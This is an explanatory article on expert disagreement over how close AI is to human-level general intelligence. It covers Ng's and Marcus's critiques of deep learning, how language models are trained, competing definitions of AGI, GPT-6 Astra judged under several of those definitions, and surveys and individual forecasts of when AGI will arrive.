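# How Far Current AI Is from Human-Level General Intelligence: Expert Views and the "Piecemeal" Critique of Deep Learning

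## The dispute and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the breadth of human intellectual ability. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which is built to do one task or a few, such as playing chess, filtering spam or estimating house prices. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit neither description well. One model can translate a letter, debug a program and discuss a contract, which no narrow system could do, but it may fail at something an office worker learns in an afternoon. Well-informed people disagree by decades about how far such systems are from human-level general intelligence, and they also disagree about what the obstacles are.

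Andrew Ng and Gary Marcus are two of the best-known critics of the claim that AGI is close. Ng, a computer scientist and the founding lead of the Google Brain research team, argues that language models gain their skills piecemeal, through laborious work on one domain after another. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argues that deep learning, the technique behind these models, lacks parts that human thinking has. Both arguments depend on how developers build models and how those models handle cases unlike their training data.

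### How developers make a language model

An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (weights) arranged in layers. Deep learning means training a network with many layers by adjusting those weights to reduce its error on examples. Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), gives the textbook case of a network trained on labeled images of handwritten digits. An algorithm adjusts the weights gradually until an image of a 2 tends to produce the output "2". Training an LLM involves the same kind of adjustment, in several stages.

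Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Engineers gather text from the public web and elsewhere and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that actually came next by reducing the loss, which for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", the loss for "Paris" is about 1.6 if the network gave it a probability of 0.2, and about 0.2 if the probability was 0.8. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns a good deal about many subjects, because it cannot predict the next line of a proof or a recipe well without learning about proofs and cooking. Nobody has to decide beforehand which subjects the model will cover.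 Ng, writing in December 2025 in The Batch (2025), the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI, credits this stage with making LLMs far more general than earlier algorithms.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer, because the web is full of lists of questions. Developers therefore train it on requests paired with good replies written by a capable person or another model. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text, and it learns to reply. The weakness of this stage is that someone has to produce the good answers first.

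Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts, so it doesn't need worked answers. For example, a model might write eight solutions to a programming problem that has automatic tests, and two might pass. Training then makes the choices that led to those two solutions more probable and the choices that led to the other six less probable. In common versions of the method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, because no attempt did better than the rest. Builders must therefore supply tasks of suitable difficulty and a reliable way to score them.

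Code with tests and mathematics with known answers suit this well. Using a web browser takes more preparation, because someone has to build a simulated website, invent errands to run on it, and write the program that checks whether the model completed each one. This setup is called an RL environment, or in Ng's phrase an "RL gym". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a supply chain of companies was building them for skills such as navigating a browser or writing financial models in Excel. Where no program can check the result, as with the tone of a letter, developers often train a second model on people's ratings and use it to score the result.

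After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. The model can use whatever a user gives it in a conversation, but the conversation does not permanently change the network.

### The training distribution

Each stage of training covers a range of cases, called the training distribution. Generalisation means performing correctly on cases that were not among the training examples. Marcus divides generalisation into interpolation, which fills in between known examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond the space they cover.

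The video game Breakout illustrates the difference. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, used RL to train networks to play Atari games from the screen image alone, and on a large sample of games they matched or beat human experts. A widely circulated video credited the system with realising that the best technique in Breakout is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a later DeepMind system on slightly altered versions of the game. They changed the height of the paddle or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen, and the system failed. A person who had played for ten minutes would adjust to the new paddle height within a few bounces. But the system had trained with the paddle at only one height, so it had never had to distinguish "meet the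 ball with the paddle" from "meet the ball at this row of the screen". Marcus concluded that it had learned "specific contingencies for particular scenarios" and had no concept of a wall.

A developer could fix this failure by training the system on games with the paddle at many heights. It would then only need to interpolate to handle a new height between two it had practised. This is easy to do for a paddle, but much of the disagreement between Ng and Marcus is about whether developers can keep doing it, domain after domain, until the training distribution covers most of what people do.

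Outside games, the edge of the training distribution is rarely so sharp. Adji Bousso Dieng, founder of the Vertaix research lab at Princeton, writes in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026) that even AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, struggles with rare proteins. Rare proteins are the same kind of object as common ones, but there are few similar examples to learn from. The edge is even harder to find for an LLM, because the model was trained on much of the public web, outsiders seldom know what else its developers added, and a question that looks new may closely resemble something in the data.

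### Two meanings of "narrow"

People have used "narrow" for two quite different things, and an argument that works against one may miss the other.

A chess program is narrow because its makers built it only to take board positions and return moves, so getting better at chess won't enable it to write a letter. An LLM accepts any request someone can put into words. If an LLM is narrow, the reason is how it acquired its skills. One team prepared data on a medical specialty, another built practice websites, and each effort may have done little to improve related skills. Ng himself distinguishes LLMs from single-purpose programs, writing in The Batch that LLMs are a more general form of intelligence than programs that predict house prices or play Go, but still far less general than people.

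One request, such as asking a chess program for a poem, is enough to show that a single-task system is narrow. Showing that a broad model's skills are piecemeal is much harder, because it requires finding a task for which nobody prepared the model and comparing its performance with that of an equally unprepared person. Impressive results across many subjects do not resolve the question, because they could be expected from either a model that generalises widely or one whose developers covered many subjects.

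### From the one-second rule to the present positions

The critique of deep learning first targeted single-task systems and now targets broad models with piecemeal skills. In November 2016, Ng led an AI team of about 1,200 people at the Chinese search company Baidu, and executives kept asking him what AI could do for them. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) offered the rule of thumb that AI can probably take over, now or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second of thought. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour in security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

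The rest of Ng's essay was cautious. He wrote that almost all recent progress came from one type of system, which takes an input A and quickly returns a simple response B. Human intelligence does much more than that, and he saw no clear path to a higher level of intelligence. Each system also did only one task and required a lot of data to learn it. A photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio.

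Marcus thought that even the rule of thumb promised too much. In *Deep Learning*, he objected that machines could not do many things that ordinary people do in a second, such as understanding sentences and reliably comprehending the world. No healthy person would mistake a parking sign for a refrigerator, or a turtle for a rifle, as an image classifier had done with a 3D-printed turtle. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers had made the turtle to fool the classifier, and a system that is fragile under attack can still be useful on ordinary pictures. His more serious objection was about scope. Deep learning excelled at sorting inputs into a limited number of categories when it had plenty of data and the test cases resembled the training cases. That did not cover common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether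 sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had even tried to tackle such questions with deep learning.

Chatbots now answer both easily, so that part of the 2018 case is out of date. Ng's rule has dated too. It never ruled out longer tasks, but a reader who took one second as a rough ceiling would have badly underestimated today's systems, which can do hours of programming. The part of Marcus's objection that survives is about distance from the training data, and he now applies it to LLMs. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, he told the interviewer Leah Hoffmann that they work pretty well on or close to the training set and break down far enough away from it. The complaint that a system can do only one thing has largely dropped out of the argument.

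Ng thinks human-level AI is far off because models improve piecemeal, with data and practice environments that people must prepare for each domain. Marcus also thinks it is far off, but because deep learning alone lacks necessary parts, such as rules over variables and models of how the world works. Others think AGI is near or already here.

This last camp is mixed, and some of its members run AI companies. Early in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was confident he knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was probably three to five years away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has gone further and twice announced that AGI has arrived. He did so first in March 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*) and again that September, after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares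 'AGI has arrived'*).

The most careful case that AGI has arrived comes from Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). They argue that general intelligence cannot require being free of error or competent at everything, because no person is either. They then assess AI by increasingly demanding levels of evidence, much as we judge one another. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, lists the levels: adequate conversation, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, then revolutionary discoveries of a kind that few humans make. They judged that the leading models had already reached the first two. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that this mistakes high test scores for flexibility in the real world, an argument they make at greater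 length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Part of the dispute is over what "AGI" means. Ng, for one, reserves the term for AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

Ng and Marcus both think current AI is far from AGI. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reports that Ng said in February 2026 that AGI is decades away. Marcus is more confident that LLMs won't lead to AGI than he is about when it will arrive. In autumn 2025 he wrote that dreams of LLMs bringing us to the cusp of AGI had fallen apart, but he had also told Hoffmann that the better idea the field needs could come tomorrow or take a decade or more.

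Ng and Marcus disagree about the cause, and so about the remedy. Ng regards the present method as slow and expensive but sound. He expects piecemeal work, along with models' limited ability to generalise, to keep progress rapid, and he would welcome a breakthrough but isn't counting on one. Marcus wants a different design that combines neural networks with the explicit rules and logic of classical AI. He would keep deep learning as one tool among many, "a power screwdriver" in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches.

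The two diagnoses are partly compatible. If networks extrapolate badly, their developers will have to extend the training data one domain at a time, which is the work Ng describes. On Marcus's view, each new RL gym widens the range over which the model can interpolate but doesn't fix the underlying fault. The two views lead to different predictions. If Ng is right, a model trained on enough domains should keep becoming more useful without a change of design, whereas if Marcus is right, the same kinds of failure should keep appearing just outside whatever the developers have covered.

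### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The strongest models hold fluent conversations on almost any subject. Johnson notes that as early as March 2025, judges in a Turing test at San Diego took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The models write, run and correct software over long stretches with little supervision, use browsers and other programs, and help with scientific research. In mathematics they have solved problems, some of them famous, that had been open for decades. They also make mistakes that a careful beginner would avoid, and their ability varies a good deal from one task to the next. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, in the summer of 2026 Ng still considered them unable to learn to drive a truck through unfamiliar rainforest after tens of minutes of practice.

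## What "human-level general intelligence" means

Ng counts the truck against today's models because he defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Under several other definitions, a model could fail to drive the truck and still qualify. His wording also leaves open which tasks and which people count. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Google DeepMind, raises both questions about a very similar older definition. If the tasks include everything that any person can do, an AGI must be able to work as a radiologist, a patent lawyer and a simultaneous interpreter, which no single person can. If they include only what an ordinary adult can do or could learn to do, the bar is much lower, but an AGI must also be able to learn. The truck example suggests that Ng means an ordinary adult, since few people can drive a truck through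 a rainforest but many could learn.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sets a much higher standard. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he proposed an "Einstein test" for it. Developers would train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The cut-off is useful because nobody could have prepared the model for the answer. But almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so a machine that fails might still have human-level intelligence.

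### A formula with no people in it

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without reference to people at all. An IQ score only places someone relative to a population, which is little use for machines that may differ by orders of magnitude. They took the common core of many informal definitions to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a sum:

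Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every μ in E

Here Υ (upsilon) is the score of an agent π, a rule that chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far. An environment μ returns an observation and a reward after each action. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about a billionth.

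As with animals, testers use rewards instead of instructions because they can't assume that an arbitrary machine understands language. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what happens. Because E is infinite, no developer could prepare an agent for each environment individually. An agent that knew only chess would score well in only a tiny part of the sum.

The formula is nearly useless as a test. No program can compute K for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that motivation. Under these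 weights, competence in an office would, oddly, hardly count, because a program that simulated an office with its staff and paperwork would be enormous. The formula also doesn't specify what score would count as human-level. Later writers have kept its emphasis on a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones.

### Economic value and percentiles

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Morris and colleagues approve of the focus on what a system can do, regardless of how it works, but they see two problems. Some activities that require intelligence have no clear economic value. Laws or ethical objections might also keep a system from doing a job it is capable of, so its economic value would understate its ability.

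Some definitions of AGI use looser economic tests. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI had already arrived. He pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep that value. Fortune (2026) observed that few AI researchers accept this definition, which is much narrower than matching the range of human cognitive skills.

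Morris and colleagues propose levels instead. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th percentile and an Exceptional one the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Above the Emerging level, they compare a system only with people who have the skill, so they would judge its English prose against that of fluent, literate adults. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They classify IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an Exceptional narrow system. They rate ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as only an Emerging general system because it was competent at short essays and simple code but weak at mathematics and factual accuracy. In their view, Competent AGI is closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's charter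 describes something more like Exceptional AGI.

The word "most" is hard to apply because DeepMind supplied no list of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts another objection, from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the scheme makes every system either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of breadth instead. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

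### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Marcus, had already provided such a list. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it takes those abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory by finding which scores tend to rise and fall together in more than a century of test results. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

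| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
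| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's 10 points are split among narrower abilities. For on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding what other people know are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, which they work out from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored 0 for adaptation and 2 for induction. The memory storage questions involve everyday tasks, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier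 in the day or laying out a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system against the descriptions. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also means that two graders may disagree.

The total is easy to misread. A system with full marks in every area except memory storage, where it scored zero, would total 90, but Hendrycks and colleagues say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the full profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to letting strong abilities make up for weak ones. Using a geometric mean instead, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5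 a total of zero. A total of 100 represents someone highly proficient in all ten areas, so many graduates would fall short of it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this definition treats breadth as coverage of ten domains and doesn't require transfer to new conditions, so a system could pass without showing that it can cope with the unfamiliar. In principle, a developer could reach 100 by raising the score in one domain at a time, which is the piecemeal progress Ng describes. Marcus's own earlier definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, is stricter because it requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's.

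As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues showed no scores for models released after GPT-5, so the figure of 57 describes a system more than a year old.

### The argument that AGI has already arrived

Chen and colleagues, whose article appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, think that critics hold machines to a standard that nobody applies to people. They assume that people have general intelligence, and they use a common informal definition of it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They divide this ability into breadth and depth. Breadth, as Johnson summarises it, means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance in those domains. They set no threshold for either because, they argue, we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, we can tell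 that a person has general intelligence and that a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates.

Next they argue that a machine doesn't have to be perfect, master everything, resemble the human brain or surpass people to have general intelligence. We don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes their account of what we do instead: "We infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". If such evidence is enough for people, they argue, it should be enough for machines. They conclude that the best models have general intelligence, because those models converse adequately and perform like experts in several fields.

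Chen and colleagues also answer the standard objections. In their view, a model of the world is only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, and LLMs can answer such questions. They concede that LLMs set no goals of their own, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, citing Stephen Hawking and an imaginary alien that talks to us only by radio. On false statements, they note that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. They criticise sceptics for "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". That criticism has force against anyone who won't say in advance which success would change their mind.

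Chen and colleagues give a weaker answer on learning. Critics object that children learn a concept from a few examples while LLMs need vast amounts of data, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of a finished skill, but the slower master can still study a new opening tonight and play it next week. An LLM whose weights no longer change can do that only as long as something outside the model stores the new information for it.

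The article's definition also shifts. Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous page, noticed that the article first measures AGI against what humans can do and later dismisses the requirement of a body as bias in favour of humans. An alien communicating by radio might well be intelligent, but that wouldn't show it could do almost all the cognitive tasks people do. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar slip in the article, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

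### The same answer from a different process

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue against inferring intelligence from behaviour, because similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds went on to sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that they could reason flexibly about people.

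Their second piece of evidence is a 2025 study, co-written by Quattrociocchi, in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two groups' final ratings often agreed, but their criteria differed. When the evidence on a politically sensitive source was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm verdict. The models tended to give a confident verdict, even when the material they were given flagged the uncertainty.

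Both examples show that agreement on one task can hide large differences, but they are a better argument for harder and more varied tests than for abandoning behavioural tests. Psychologists would find the limits of a pigeon's understanding by giving it further tasks, and the news study revealed a difference through how the models behaved when evidence was poor. A model that learned to withhold judgement in those cases would remove that particular difference.

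In another reply on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin begins with an old thought experiment about a look-up table so large that it contains a suitable response to anything anyone could type. The table would pass every typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. No such table could exist in practice, but Maudlin also gives a more practical comparison. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but shouldn't trust that glance after learning that many people have been making imitation fruit. What we can infer from a thing's appearance depends on what we know about where it came from.

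This matters for the evidence that Chen and colleagues use, because exams are designed for people. If someone passes a bar exam, an employer can safely assume much that the exam never tested, such as that she'll remember tomorrow what a client told her today. No one can safely assume this about an LLM. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing but none for storing memories, a combination that would be very rare in a person. So it is reasonable to require direct evidence that a machine has the abilities we take for granted in a human candidate.

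In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) goes further and argues that the known mechanism of LLMs, statistical prediction of the next token, already explains what they do without any appeal to intelligence. But the same reasoning would show that people aren't intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human speech completely in terms of neurons.

Practical usefulness was part of the idea of AGI from the beginning. Morris and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology, which described systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. This history complicates another of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' arguments, that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence that transfers to new situations, and that later writers watered it down to benchmark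 scores or economic value.

These critics set some requirements that a typical person could not meet. It is fair to ask AI to pursue goals for months, notice when a task has changed, and remember last week, because an ordinary adult does all three. But they also want resistance to systematic failure and transfer between domains without task-specific tuning. People make systematic errors of reasoning, and an accountant who wants to become an electrician needs years of training. The critics also cite the small share of firms that report meaningful returns from AI, but that figure reflects companies and products, and no one applies such a standard to an individual. The research firm Forrester makes a related complaint in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, saying that several of the ten requirements for AGI that Marcus named in a bet look more like superintelligence.

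Chen and colleagues set the bar too low on memory and learning. Someone with severe amnesia may talk and reason well, and few of us would deny that they are intelligent, but they could not do most jobs. Chen and colleagues make a good case that LLMs have a general kind of intelligence, but their case for human-level AGI is much weaker by the definition they started from, because learning an unfamiliar job is a cognitive task that almost every adult can do.

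### GPT-6 Astra under four definitions

Whether AGI has arrived depends on which definition you choose. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", though Axios (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether the model met the definition. Days later, Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and Forrester quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

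Chen and colleagues had already classed weaker models as AGI, so Astra also qualifies by their standard. It can draft a tax return, lay out a circuit board and format a legal contract.

On DeepMind's levels, Astra is plausibly a Competent AGI. There is some direct evidence that it can learn new skills, which is the hardest part to establish. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organisation ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of game levels. Astra scored 99.9% in that run, with OpenAI's own software managing its memory, but its best score with plainer software was 62.7%. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, because the people tested were members of the public and the games are small, closed worlds. Nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults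 on most cognitive tasks, as DeepMind's Competent level requires.

OpenAI's charter sets a different test, outperforming people at most paid work, and AI has not been shown to pass it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, listed under professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, listed under computer use. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, and the results don't establish whether Astra meets the charter's test.

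Astra probably falls short of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues because of its memory. In OpenAI's coding product, Codex, it can keep notes during long tasks and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and external search as workarounds that hide a missing ability. A strict grader who applied the same view to Astra's notes would give it few or no points for memory storage, so its total could hardly exceed 90 even with full marks for everything else. A lenient grader who accepted the notes could award more. Ng's definition is stricter, because a single intellectual task that people can learn and Astra can't is enough to rule it out. Forrester calls Astra AGI under its own definition, but found that the model lost what it had learned while playing the ARC games when the run ended.

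## Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how it is defined, as do judgments of today's models. Forecast dates can also depend on the wording of the question, even when the event is nearly the same. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, encountered this problem in its October 2023 survey of AI researchers, then the largest of its kind.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It found addresses for 20,066 people, of which 18,459 worked. After paying some of them in a pilot and comparing response rates, it offered everyone $50. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%. The full results did not appear in a journal until October 2025, so they look more recent than they are. The respondents had seen ChatGPT,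 but none of the models that now work on a task for hours.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked 1,714 people when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a separate group of 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

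Each person gave three years, each paired with a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The group's "50% year" is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, even if few people chose that year. For example, three respondents who gave probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% for 2047 would average 50%, even though they disagree widely.

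| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The forecast dates for the two should be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so it is unlikely that the task question simply went to more optimistic respondents. Most of the gap must come from the questions themselves.

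Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they point to two differences between the questions. Before the general question about occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs probably brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain some of the gap, but hardly seven decades of it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, which would have meant ignoring the instructions.

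A smaller change in the wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave a year for each listed probability, and the other half gave a probability for each listed year. On the question about tasks, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

These results make 2047 a poor summary of what researchers believed. Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts kept the questions nearly the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. But between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the arrival of large language models, the date for occupations had moved 28 years later.

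### Surveys since 2023

In early 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Marcus's side can fairly cite this result, but it doesn't show when respondents expected AGI, since a researcher could give that answer and still expect it within ten years by another method. It was also unclear whether "current approaches" included large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which developers had only recently begun.

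The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel more precise questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, and of the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AI that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The AI also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened,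 the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The headline year of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach one half between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

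The institute has had trouble before with questions about the panel's future opinions. In its first report, it asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030, then presented the answers as probabilities. But a forecaster who is certain that a quarter of the panel will call progress "rapid" does not necessarily think rapid progress has a one-in-four chance. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised the report after readers objected. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a definite event, that a majority of the panel will agree.

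Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours reports that, as of February 2026, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, their median forecast was about 50 years away. Unlike the institute's definition, theirs requires general robotic skill, but it doesn't require a system to do long projects or have original scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet the Metaculus definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

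### Individual forecasts

Individuals differ even more than these groups. Two of the forecasts below come from a discussion Patel hosted between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises their positions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, gave their views on Patel's podcast in autumn 2025, before most of the recent advances.

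| Who | Date | Forecast | What they mean | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | February 2026 | Decades away | AI that can do any intellectual task a human can | Models improve one domain at a time |
| Gary Marcus | Autumn 2025 | No date, but LLMs won't get there | Flexibility and reliability comparable to a person's | Networks fail far from their training data |
| Richard Sutton | September 2025 | No date, but LLMs are a dead end | Learning from experience, as animals do | LLMs imitate people and don't learn from what happens to them |
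| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade | AI that can do any economically valuable task | Agents can't yet learn continually or use computers well |
| Heads of AI companies, including Altman and Hassabis | January 2025 | Two to five years | Varies, often unclear | Confidence in the next generation of models |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Median of 2040 | Full automation | Better software alone probably won't cause an explosion |
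| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than 50% before 2029 | AI more competent than any human expert | AI will soon automate AI research |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | By 2030, perhaps 2027 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | AI research has results that a computer can check |
| Jensen Huang | September 2026 | Already here | None given | The release of GPT-6 Astra |

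The dates in the table can't be meaningfully averaged because they refer to different milestones. Huang and Ng could agree on every fact about GPT-6 Astra and still give answers decades apart. Kokotajlo and Patel forecast a more demanding milestone than ordinary human ability, yet expect it long before Ng expects AGI.

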